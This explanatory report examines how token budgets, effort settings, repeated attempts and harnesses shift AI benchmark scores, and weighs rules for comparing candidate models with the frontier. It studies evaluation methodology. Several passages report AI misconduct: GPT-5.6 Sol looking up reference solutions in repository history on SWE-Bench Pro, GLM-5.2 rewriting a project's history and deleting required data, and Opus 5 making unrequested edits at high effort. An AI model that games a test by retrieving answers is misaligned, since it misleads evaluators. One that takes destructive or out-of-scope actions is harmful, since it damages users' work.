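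The percentages in the post are also probably relative increases. The post reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens, while the paper reports a gain of 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million. The curves never fall, so the gain over the narrower range can't be the larger one if both are in points. The models averaged about 42% on that benchmark at the full budget, so a relative gain of 22% would mean they averaged about 34% at 1 million tokens, which is 7 or 8 points lower. On the software benchmarks, where they averaged about 66%, a relative gain of 25% would be roughly 13 points.

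A coding evaluation that stops at 1 million tokens would therefore miss a large gain, while stopping at 16 million would miss very little.

### More answers and more attempts

Part of the improvement comes from letting the model submit more than one answer. Between the first submission and the best result in the run, scores rose by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam), with gains of about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench and about 10 on TerminalBench. Most published evaluations allow only one submission. The number allowed can by itself change a score by more than the gap between two models ranked next to each other.

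Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks the difference was not statistically significant. Models usually made most of their progress within three or four submissions, but on Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13 to get 90% of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues had removed that benchmark's multiple-choice questions, because a model that learns whether each answer is right could try each option until it found the correct one.

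The study then compares serial scaling, where one run gets the whole budget, with parallel scaling, where ten independent runs each get a tenth of it and are scored by pass@10.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
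| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

For questions that need no tools, starting over takes little compute and often leads to a different answer. In a programming task, the model may need hundreds of thousands of tokens to read the code and try anything, so ten short runs can all stop too early. Splitting the budget across runs helps on such tasks only when each run has enough tokens for a serious attempt.

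HealthBench scores barely rise with more tokens in the earlier table but rise 28 points here, partly because the scoring differs. The earlier table uses the benchmark's continuous score. For pass@10, McFadyen and colleagues count any answer scoring above 0.38 as a success, so a model needs only one such answer in ten attempts.

### Newer models use large budgets better

Newer models have benefited more from extra tokens than older ones. According to AISI, larger token budgets on cyber tasks mostly raised the cost before November 2025, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. More recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical evaluations.

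McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task to find the source of the improvement. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it. Newer models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, with the largest increases on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably, except on HealthBench. Newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks.

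Newer models don't gain more from every kind of extra compute. On all five main benchmarks, the advantage of ten short runs over one long run shrank as models improved. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run. Newer models also gained less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they were more often right the first time. With only six models, these trends are tentative, but they suggest that recent progress has mainly improved long, continuous work.

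The token budget affects the gap between two models as well as each model's score, so the institute recommends comparing generations at the same budget. An older model may score close to the frontier at 1 million tokens but far below it at 50 million.

In AISI's cyber results, models could complete much longer tasks when given more tokens. AISI measures task length by how long a skilled human would take, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. At the current frontier, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

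For models released over the past year, the rate of progress was also about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

A tight token budget lowers scores most on the longest tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a person would take. A task that took a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

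Models must also fail long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. If tokens were the only limit on these horizons, this relationship implies that a budget 20 times larger would extend the horizon at least 20-fold, but it extended about sevenfold.

AISI says it set the 2.5-million-token cap because, without it, the best models succeeded too often for the tests to yield a time horizon. The cap kept the models comparable but understated what all of them could do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

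### Effort settings on a single scale

Each effort setting produces its own set of answers, so studying effort needs a different kind of experiment. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) treats each combination of model and effort level as if it were a separate model. The benchmark, built at Meta, has 820 original problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. In one, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letter is probably a fake, because its letterhead has a ZIP code and the United States did not introduce ZIP codes until 1963.

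Patel and colleagues placed 53 configurations on one ability scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. Their model is

y = a(θ − b) + γ + ε

where y is the score on a problem, converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 1). θ is the ability of the configuration, b is the problem's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the problem separates strong from weak candidates. The term γ corrects for how lenient the judge is, since language models grade the answers, and ε is noise. The unit of θ is the logit. On a problem with a = 1 where a configuration scores 50%, another one that is 0.9 logits stronger would score about 71%.

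The leaderboard spans roughly three logits, and changing a model's effort level can move its score across a good part of that range. From low to high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 logits, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.88, GPT-5.4 Mini 0.74, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.65, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 0.62 each. These gains are much larger than the uncertainty on most estimates, which is about ±0.05. Patel and colleagues point out that they are as large as the gap between two distinct frontier models.

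Turning reasoning off has an even larger effect. The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B scored −0.85 without reasoning and +0.17 at medium effort.

The gains nearly disappear at the highest effort settings. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 0.012 logits from high to extra high effort, which is indistinguishable from zero. Grok 4.6 similarly made nearly all of its gain on Artificial Analysis' index between low and medium effort.

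The gains also depended on the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Low to medium | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | +0.42 | +0.12 to +0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| Following constraints | +0.17 | +0.21 |

World-knowledge problems were among those that gained least from the second step, also at 0.12 to 0.13 logits. This is plausible because longer reasoning can help a model combine facts but can't supply facts it never learned. Raising effort will therefore improve a model's score more on a benchmark made mostly of logic problems than on one that tests knowledge.

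The scoring favours high effort because Patel and colleagues left out cut-off and empty responses, which long reasoning sometimes produced. They treated these as missing data because they attributed them to technical failures. For GPT-5.4 at extra high effort, 2.3% of responses failed. Extra high scored above high when these were left out, but below it when they were counted as zero. Leaving them out gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but doesn't reflect that a customer who receives an empty response has no answer. GIM consists of single questions with single replies, so it doesn't cover long agentic work.

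### Why the highest setting need not give the highest score

More effort raises scores on average. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, examined its effect on individual tasks. They ran eight models at several effort settings on mathematics questions (AIME 2026), science questions (GPQA Diamond), Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, keeping the tasks, prompts and software the same for each model.

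At higher effort settings, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some they had solved at a lower setting. On Terminal-Bench, this happened to all eight models between their lowest and highest settings. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. On GPQA, when Inkling went from low to medium effort, it correctly answered 21 questions it had previously missed and missed five it had previously answered correctly.

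Chance could explain much of this. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per setting. If high and extra high effort were equally good for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 changed results would split at least as unevenly as eight to five more than half the time. In a separate check with four runs per task, they found reversals at about the rate chance would produce. They do not claim that higher effort lowers a model's probability of solving a given task. But published rankings often rest on equally few runs, and a difference of three tasks out of 89 changes a score by 3.4 percentage points.

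Other declines are harder to attribute to luck. On 200 questions in *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini fell from 15.5% (31 correct answers) to 8.0% (16). The paper suggests this happens because a model that reasons for longer picks up more details of the image, and if it misreads them, the mistakes carry into the rest of its reasoning.

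Researchers had described such declines before. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance. Inverse scaling means that scores fall as a model gets more compute. The paper's results come from an earlier generation of models, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is today. Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which found lower accuracy at higher effort in most of its runs.

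Higher effort can also change what the model does, and a benchmark may penalise the change. Sun and colleagues found that models checked their own work more at higher settings, whether or not they passed the task. In one Terminal-Bench task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower setting but failed at maximum effort because it rewrote the project's history and deleted an entry that the test required it to keep.

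Claude Opus 5, a commercial release, also scored slightly lower at max than at extra high effort on Frontier-Bench and Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance at half the token*. The article quotes an explanation from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of another benchmark, FrontierCode, which tests code quality. A solution fails FrontierCode if it has any flaw that a project's maintainer would refuse to accept, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The benchmark counts unnecessary changes as errors, and Lee has observed that Opus 5 tends to make more of them at higher effort. In his example, the model fixed a bug at low effort by changing one character, but at extra high effort it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

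It is less clear whether Opus 5's overall FrontierCode score drops when effort is raised above medium. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*, a catalogue of results, lists Opus 5 at medium effort but GPT-6 Astra at max and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at extra high. That would make sense if medium was Opus 5's best setting, but a result at one setting can't show that the score drops at higher ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* doesn't mention a drop.

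Anthropic has directly confirmed that another of its models performed best on one benchmark below the top effort setting. A correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort, not at max as the first version had said.

Higher reasoning effort did not raise scores in *LOLPlay* (2026), where models play the video game League of Legends in real time. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5, 4 and 4. Slow responses may explain the lower scores, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of delay, and differences of one to three tasks are small.

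Easy tests can hide the effect of reasoning effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores for Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two programming tasks, because the model already had nearly everything right at the default level. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model scores 97.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at both high and max effort, but on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles its score rises from 88.3% at high effort to 90.4% at max.

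A higher score at a higher effort setting can be misleading. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment included each project's history, which sometimes contained the correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower in the corrected version at their highest settings. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from searching for the answer more often.

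A lower reasoning setting can use more inference compute than a higher one. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much as running it at low effort. With reasoning off, the model made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4, and each call reprocessed the growing history.

Sun and colleagues got better results by combining settings. They ran each task at the lowest reasoning effort and repeated it at the highest only if an external check found the answer wrong. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 88.6% of tasks this way, compared with 83.0% when every task ran at the highest effort, and the cost was 17.4% lower. The comparison isn't quite even, because the combined method gets a second attempt and needs a reliable check. But it means that the highest score available from a set of weights may come from a configuration the provider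 doesn't offer.

The way developers train effort settings gives no reason to expect scores to rise with every increase in effort. Training with a length penalty like DeepSeek's rewards good average results over many problems, so it does not ensure that a longer answer is at least as good on each problem, or on a benchmark with different rules from those used in training. To find a model's best setting on a particular benchmark, an evaluator has to test several, with enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from chance.

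## Rules for choosing which settings to compare

Some benchmark scores hardly change with inference compute. For those, a single score at any reasonable budget is enough, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Scores on many harder benchmarks depend on compute, so comparing a candidate with a reference model requires a rule for choosing each model's configuration.

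If the candidate runs in a configuration that lowers its score, the evaluator may miss a model that matches the frontier. If the reference model runs in one, the threshold drops, and the evaluator may wrongly include a model that is well behind.

### Two invented models

Suppose we run a frontier model F and a candidate C on the same benchmark at four token budgets, which count both input and output. F costs $5 per million tokens and C costs $1.

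| Tokens per task | F's score | F's cost | C's score | C's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | $0.05 | 52 | $0.01 |
| 100,000 | 60 | $0.50 | 61 | $0.10 |
| 1 million | 70 | $5 | 66 | $1 |
| 10 million | 78 | $50 | 67 | $10 |

Suppose also that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the tokens between these budgets. F then scores 60 + 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 63, at 200,000 tokens. The default budget is 100,000 tokens for F and 1 million for C.

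| Comparison | F | C | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60 | 66 | C |
| 100,000 tokens each | 60 | 61 | C |
| 1 million tokens each | 70 | 66 | F |
| $1 per task each | About 63 | 66 | C |
| $10 per task each | About 72 | 67 | F |
| Largest budget | 78 | 67 | F |

Let x be the number of tenfold increases above 100,000 tokens. F scores 60 + 10x and C scores 61 + 5x, so the curves cross at x = 0.2, or about 158,000 tokens. If the models get equal money instead of equal tokens, their scores are level at about $2.15 per task.

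An evaluator can also mix two rules by accident. If the provider has published only F's score of 60 at the default setting and the evaluator tests C at its largest budget, C appears to beat the frontier by 7 points. F would beat C by 11 if it had the same budget. Retesting F would correct the error but can be expensive. The runs of GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each.

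### Default settings

Testing every model at its default setting shows what customers get if they change nothing, which is useful for estimating the effects of ordinary use. But providers also choose defaults for speed and cost, so the score partly reflects a commercial decision.

A provider can easily change that decision. If C's provider lowered the default to 10,000 tokens, C would score 52 against F's 60 and no longer appear to match it, although any customer could still select a larger budget. Adjusting a default could also change the result unintentionally, and OpenAI has repeatedly adjusted ChatGPT's default reasoning times.

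Comparing models at their default settings can miss a candidate whose default is low, and in the example it wrongly includes C because F's default is low. A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties can change only its own default, so deliberate manipulation would mostly lead to missed models.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it published benchmark results from the model's extra high effort setting. HackerNoon's *OpenAI GPT-5.2*, which relies mainly on Reddit threads for this, reports that some users accused the company of "cheating" and argued for comparing ordinary settings. They objected that ChatGPT Plus subscribers reportedly could use only medium or high effort, and that the scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro came from its standard mode.

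GPT-5.2's published lead over Gemini 3 Pro varied widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with about 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores were 80.0% and 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, and 92.4% and 91.9% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

HackerNoon concludes that Gemini 3 Pro would probably be level with GPT-5.2 or slightly ahead at equal inference compute, but this is a guess because it gives no such results. The accusation of cheating is also too strong, because extra high was one of GPT-5.2's five effort levels and developers could pay to use it. The users had a fair point about what a subscriber could expect, since OpenAI's figures were evidence only of what GPT-5.2 could do at its highest effort level.

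### The highest setting offered

Developers often announce a new model with scores from its top setting. Comparing top settings shows how good each product is for a customer willing to wait and pay. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* similarly allows each reasoning model as many output tokens as its developer permits, while limiting models without reasoning to 16,384.

In the example, this rule puts F ahead by 78 to 67, but only because both providers offer budgets of 10 million tokens. If F's provider offered at most 100,000, C would lead by 67 to 60, and the comparison would wrongly count C as matching the frontier. If C's provider offered only small budgets, the evaluator might miss a model that could match the frontier with a larger one. A provider can also move its most expensive setting into a separate product and argue that it is no longer a setting of the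 same model.

Some published scores come from settings that customers can't buy. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that one of OpenAI's edits to its GPT-6 Astra launch post after publication raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company said it was investigating whether to reverse the change. The 5.5% score is better evidence of what customers can do with Sol, and the 11.5% score is better evidence of what OpenAI's own staff can do with it.

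For a model with open weights, "the highest setting offered" has no clear meaning. The developer's list of settings applies only to its own service. Another company that hosts the same weights can offer a different list, and people who run the weights themselves can go beyond both lists, for example by having the model make more attempts.

The number of repeated attempts has no natural maximum. METR cites the programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. These gains require a way to recognise a correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which METR also cites, found that majority voting and similar selection methods improved little after several hundred samples.

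An evaluator could test an open-weight model at the developer's recommended maximum setting, but users can exceed it. The evaluator could instead state how much inference compute the test allows, so that the result doesn't depend on which settings the developer offers. Closed models have a milder version of this problem, because their customers can also use more compute by repeating requests.

### Equal tokens

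McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, across a wide range, especially when the results will inform safety or policy decisions. Matching tokens shows which model achieves more with the same amount of input and output. It also prevents a provider from winning just by letting its own model run longer.

The range of budgets needs to be wide because a comparison at one matched budget can mislead. C leads F at 100,000 tokens but trails at 1 million, so the choice of budget determines which model looks better. Results at low budgets show what someone with little money could do with a model, including someone who wants to misuse it, and results at high budgets show what a well-resourced group could do.

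AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it identifies by checking whether a model can still solve new tasks when given more compute. In its suite of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Giving every model 1 million tokens would treat them equally but understate what they can do.

A shared test setup also does not guarantee that each model performs at its best, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge. The same software, prompts and method of summarising old context may suit one developer's models better than another's.

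Two models that generate the same number of tokens can use different amounts of computation, because each token takes about two operations per active parameter. Suppose F has 200 billion active parameters and C has 40 billion. Generating a million tokens then takes about 4 × 10^17 operations with F and 8 × 10^16 with C. If F is limited to 8 × 10^16 operations, it can generate only 200,000 tokens and scores about 63, while C scores 66. C therefore leads when both use the same computation, although it trails when both generate a million tokens.

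Matching computation directly would avoid this problem, but developers of closed models rarely publish the number of active parameters, so an outside evaluator can count the tokens billed but usually can't convert them into operations.

Token counts for the same text can also differ greatly between models, because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. TensorZero's *Stop comparing price per million tokens* reports that requests with a lot of tool use cost 5.3 times as much with Claude Opus 4.7 as with GPT-5.4, although Claude's list price was twice as high. That implies about 2.65 times as many tokens for the same input. The figure comes from one software company's measurements of one kind of work, so it doesn't establish a general ratio, but it shows that the same token budget can allow one model far less text than another.

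The result also depends on which tokens the budget counts. A budget for total tokens counts an agent's history again at every step, even though the provider may store the results of processing it and do little new computation. A budget for output tokens alone ignores all reading. Counting repeated input makes a model that works in many small steps look worse relative to one that writes long reasoning, and counting only output does the opposite. A developer could therefore favour its own model by choosing which tokens to count.

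Comparing models at the same low token budget can wrongly count a model like C as matching the frontier, even though its advantage disappears with more compute. It can also miss a small, cheap model that needs five times as many tokens as F to get the same result. Someone running that small model on their own computers may have no trouble generating the extra tokens.

### Equal cost

Comparing models at equal cost shows how much capability a buyer gets for a given amount of money. It partly accounts for differences in model size and tokenizers, because both affect the bill. Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize publish costs alongside their scores, so readers can make this comparison for many models. METR argues that the cost should ideally include all spending on the task, including the experiments an agent runs as well as tokens.

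When models are compared at the same low cost per task, those that give good value but can't do the hardest tasks tend to qualify as frontier models. At $1 per task, C scores 66 and F about 63, so C appears to be at the frontier. At $5, C reaches only 66.7, while F reaches 70.

A provider can also change the result by changing its price, without changing the model. If C's provider raised its price from $1 to $5 per million tokens, a dollar would buy 200,000 tokens, and C would score about 62.5, just behind F. A provider with many customers would lose business this way, but one trying to stay out of a regulated class might accept the loss. An open-weight model has no single price, because each hosting company sets its own.

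Cost per task is a better basis for comparing settings than price per token. GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only 75% more per task at maximum effort, according to The Next Web. If the two models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Astra used about 30% fewer per task.

METR describes one way to combine cost and score, the "cost-of-pass" of Erol and colleagues (2025). It divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success, which gives the average cost of a correct answer if the model can keep retrying. If the benchmark scores are treated as probabilities, a correct answer at 1 million tokens costs $7.14 with F ($5 / 0.70) and $1.52 with C ($1 / 0.66). C costs less by this measure at every budget in the example. But a benchmark average can't replace the probability for each task in this formula, just as it can't in the pass@k formula.

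METR also describes a score adjusted for expenditure, where the evaluator states how many dollars a point is worth, converts the cost to points and subtracts it from the score. If a point is worth $0.10, C's best result in the table is 61 − 1 = 60, at 100,000 tokens, and F's is 60 − 5 = 55. If a point is worth $10, F's best is 78 − 5 = 73 and C's is 67 − 1 = 66. This makes sense for a company that knows what a correct answer is worth. A regulator would have to choose the value of a point, and that choice would determine which model scored higher.

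### The best score under a ceiling

An evaluator can set an upper limit on compute and take each model's best score from any configuration within it, instead of giving both models the same budget. The two rules give the same result for F and C because their scores never fall as compute increases. The rules differ when a model does worse with more compute, as some do at their highest effort settings, because the limit lets the evaluator use the score from a lower setting.

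This rule shows what someone with a given amount of money or compute could get out of the weights, so it is well suited to assessing risk. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a related approach in METR's measurements of task length, giving models token limits high enough for their success rates to level off. METR points out that a plateau score is undefined for models whose performance never levels off, so the evaluator still needs a limit for them.

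ARC Prize has set very different cost limits. Entries in its Kaggle competition had to run within $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry under the competition's 2025 limits scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. For commercial models, a note on the ARC Prize leaderboard lists a limit of $10,000 per run, but ARC Prize published all twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs even though each cost more than that.

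A model's score can depend heavily on the spending limit. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 from late 2024 scored 76% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at a hundred times that cost, an estimated $20,000. An evaluator with a limit of $1,000 per task would have recorded 76%.

The order of two current models can change twice as the cost ceiling rises. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) gives costs and scores on the edition of Artificial Analysis' index in use that September. Among these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol leads under a ceiling of $0.43 per task, scoring 57 at high effort against 48 for Kimi K3 at low effort, which cost $0.24. Kimi K3 leads once the ceiling reaches $0.84, the cost of its maximum effort setting, which scored 60. GPT-5.6 Sol leads again when the ceiling allows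 its maximum effort setting, which scored 61 and cost roughly $1.05 if the article's cost ratios refer to that setting.

| Ceiling per task | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 48 | 57 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| $1.00 | 60 | 57 | Kimi K3 |
| $1.10 | 60 | 61 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Both models have settings that Tom's Hardware does not list, including Sol's extra high effort, which could change the middle row. An evaluator who uses a ceiling therefore has to test enough settings to find the best one below it.

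Testing many settings can inflate the best score, because scores vary by chance between runs and the highest is likely to be a lucky one. If six settings are equally good and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the six will overstate the true score by about 2.5 points on average. The evaluator can correct for this by running the winning setting again and publishing only the new score.

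Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. The Next Web reports that they used the term after OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra. OpenAI responded that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software and the run. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a deliberate search from ordinary noise unless the company publishes every run.

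Developers know their own models better than their competitors', so they may find the best configuration for their own model and settle for an adequate one for a competitor's. This makes the new model look better in a launch announcement. A provider that wants to stay below a regulatory threshold has the opposite incentive and may put little work into finding its own model's best configuration.

If the ceiling is too low, an evaluator can miss a candidate that needs a lot of compute, or wrongly include one that does well only on small budgets. C, for example, matches or beats F under any ceiling up to about $2.15 per task. Raising the ceiling reduces both errors, provided the evaluator searches equally hard for the best configuration of each model.

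### The whole curve

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single benchmark numbers hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed plotting performance against inference compute. He also wanted benchmarks and companies' "preparedness frameworks", their internal rules for dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic high-compute use. AISI likewise recommends publishing such curves and treating the final score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops.

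Successive tenfold increases in tokens add 10, 10 and then 8 points to F's score, and 9, 5 and then 1 to C's. The curves show that C has almost stopped improving and that F would probably score above 78 with a larger budget.

A curve also shows how much compute each model needs for a given score. C reaches 60 with about 77,000 tokens, which cost $0.08, while F needs 100,000 tokens, which cost $0.50. C does not reach 70 at any budget in the example. C therefore matches F's default performance for less than a sixth of the cost, but it does not match everything F can do.

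An evaluator can measure the points on the curve by recording when a single long run first reaches each score, or by running the model separately with each budget. METR warns that the two methods give comparable results only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. Someone with a week to solve a problem starts differently from someone with a day, and a model told its token limit may also change its approach. METR thinks evaluators should ideally tell the model its budget and how they will score it.

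Whether C matches F depends on which budgets are compared. If matching at one budget is enough, C qualifies because it leads below 158,000 tokens. That rule would also admit many small, efficient models, since a frontier model's advantage is often smallest at small budgets. If C has to match F at every budget, it fails, and a provider could keep a very capable model out of the class by making it perform badly at tiny budgets. Comparing the upper ends of the curves avoids both problems, but people then have to agree where the upper end is.

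Curves are harder to manipulate than single scores because a reader can see where the models' ranking changes. A developer could still stop the plot just before a competitor overtakes its model, or leave out a setting where its own model does badly. Full curves also cost more to produce. AISI is developing methods to forecast scores at high budgets from runs at lower budgets.

Published leaderboards already contain parts of these curves. Artificial Analysis lists effort settings as separate entries, each a point on a curve, and readers have to decide which entries to compare. ARC Prize specifies the reasoning levels and token limits for each new model in a configuration, and it publishes the outputs, running times, costs and individual task scores from its public tests. On its leaderboard, a line connects the same model's results at different reasoning levels.

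Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its composite index uses item response theory, the method behind GIM's ability scale, to compare models evaluated on different tests. Some entries in the index each cover a single effort level, including those for Grok-3 mini.

Epoch AI can choose the settings only for the tests it runs itself. According to its *FAQ*, the index also uses scores reported by benchmark developers and, for a set of older benchmarks, scores from model developers' reports. Those scores come with whatever settings the developers chose. The *FAQ* raises the possibility that developers release only their best scores. If this inflates the reference model's value, a comparison may miss a candidate, and if it inflates the candidate's value, the comparison may wrongly include it. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change slightly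 even when its own results haven't.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Two tests can use the same effort setting but differ in how they handle the model's earlier work. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, manages its context and provides any tools. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's provider. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations.

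| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

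The choice of harness mattered more than the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, so its higher scores can't be due to a larger budget. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

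OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, scoring 99.9% at high effort. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the score ARC Prize reports at max effort. News coverage often compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web admits its own article did. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

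OpenAI had already objected to ARC Prize's test conditions in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move and gradually lost the record of what it had tried. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

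OpenAI reasonably argues that tests should use these settings because it trains and sells its models with them, so a test without them measures a configuration that few customers use. ARC Prize argues, also reasonably, that tests should use the Standard harness instead, because a shared interface makes comparisons between developers fair.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but was willing to allow general settings that any API user can turn on and that the provider did not develop for the test. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make the comparison uneven, but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

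The Decoder's headline comparison shows why the settings need to be reported. It compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol used OpenAI's harness on the public games, while Opus 5 used ARC Prize's harness on a semi-private set. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, so the choice of games may matter as well.

The same mistake could change a frontier comparison. Suppose an evaluator records Astra at 62.7% with the Standard harness, then tests a candidate with its own provider's features. A candidate that scored 70% would appear to exceed Astra, even if Astra would score 99.9% with its provider's features. If instead Astra were tested with its provider's features and the candidate with the Standard harness, a candidate that scored 62% would appear to be far below Astra, although the two models would be almost level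 on the Standard harness.

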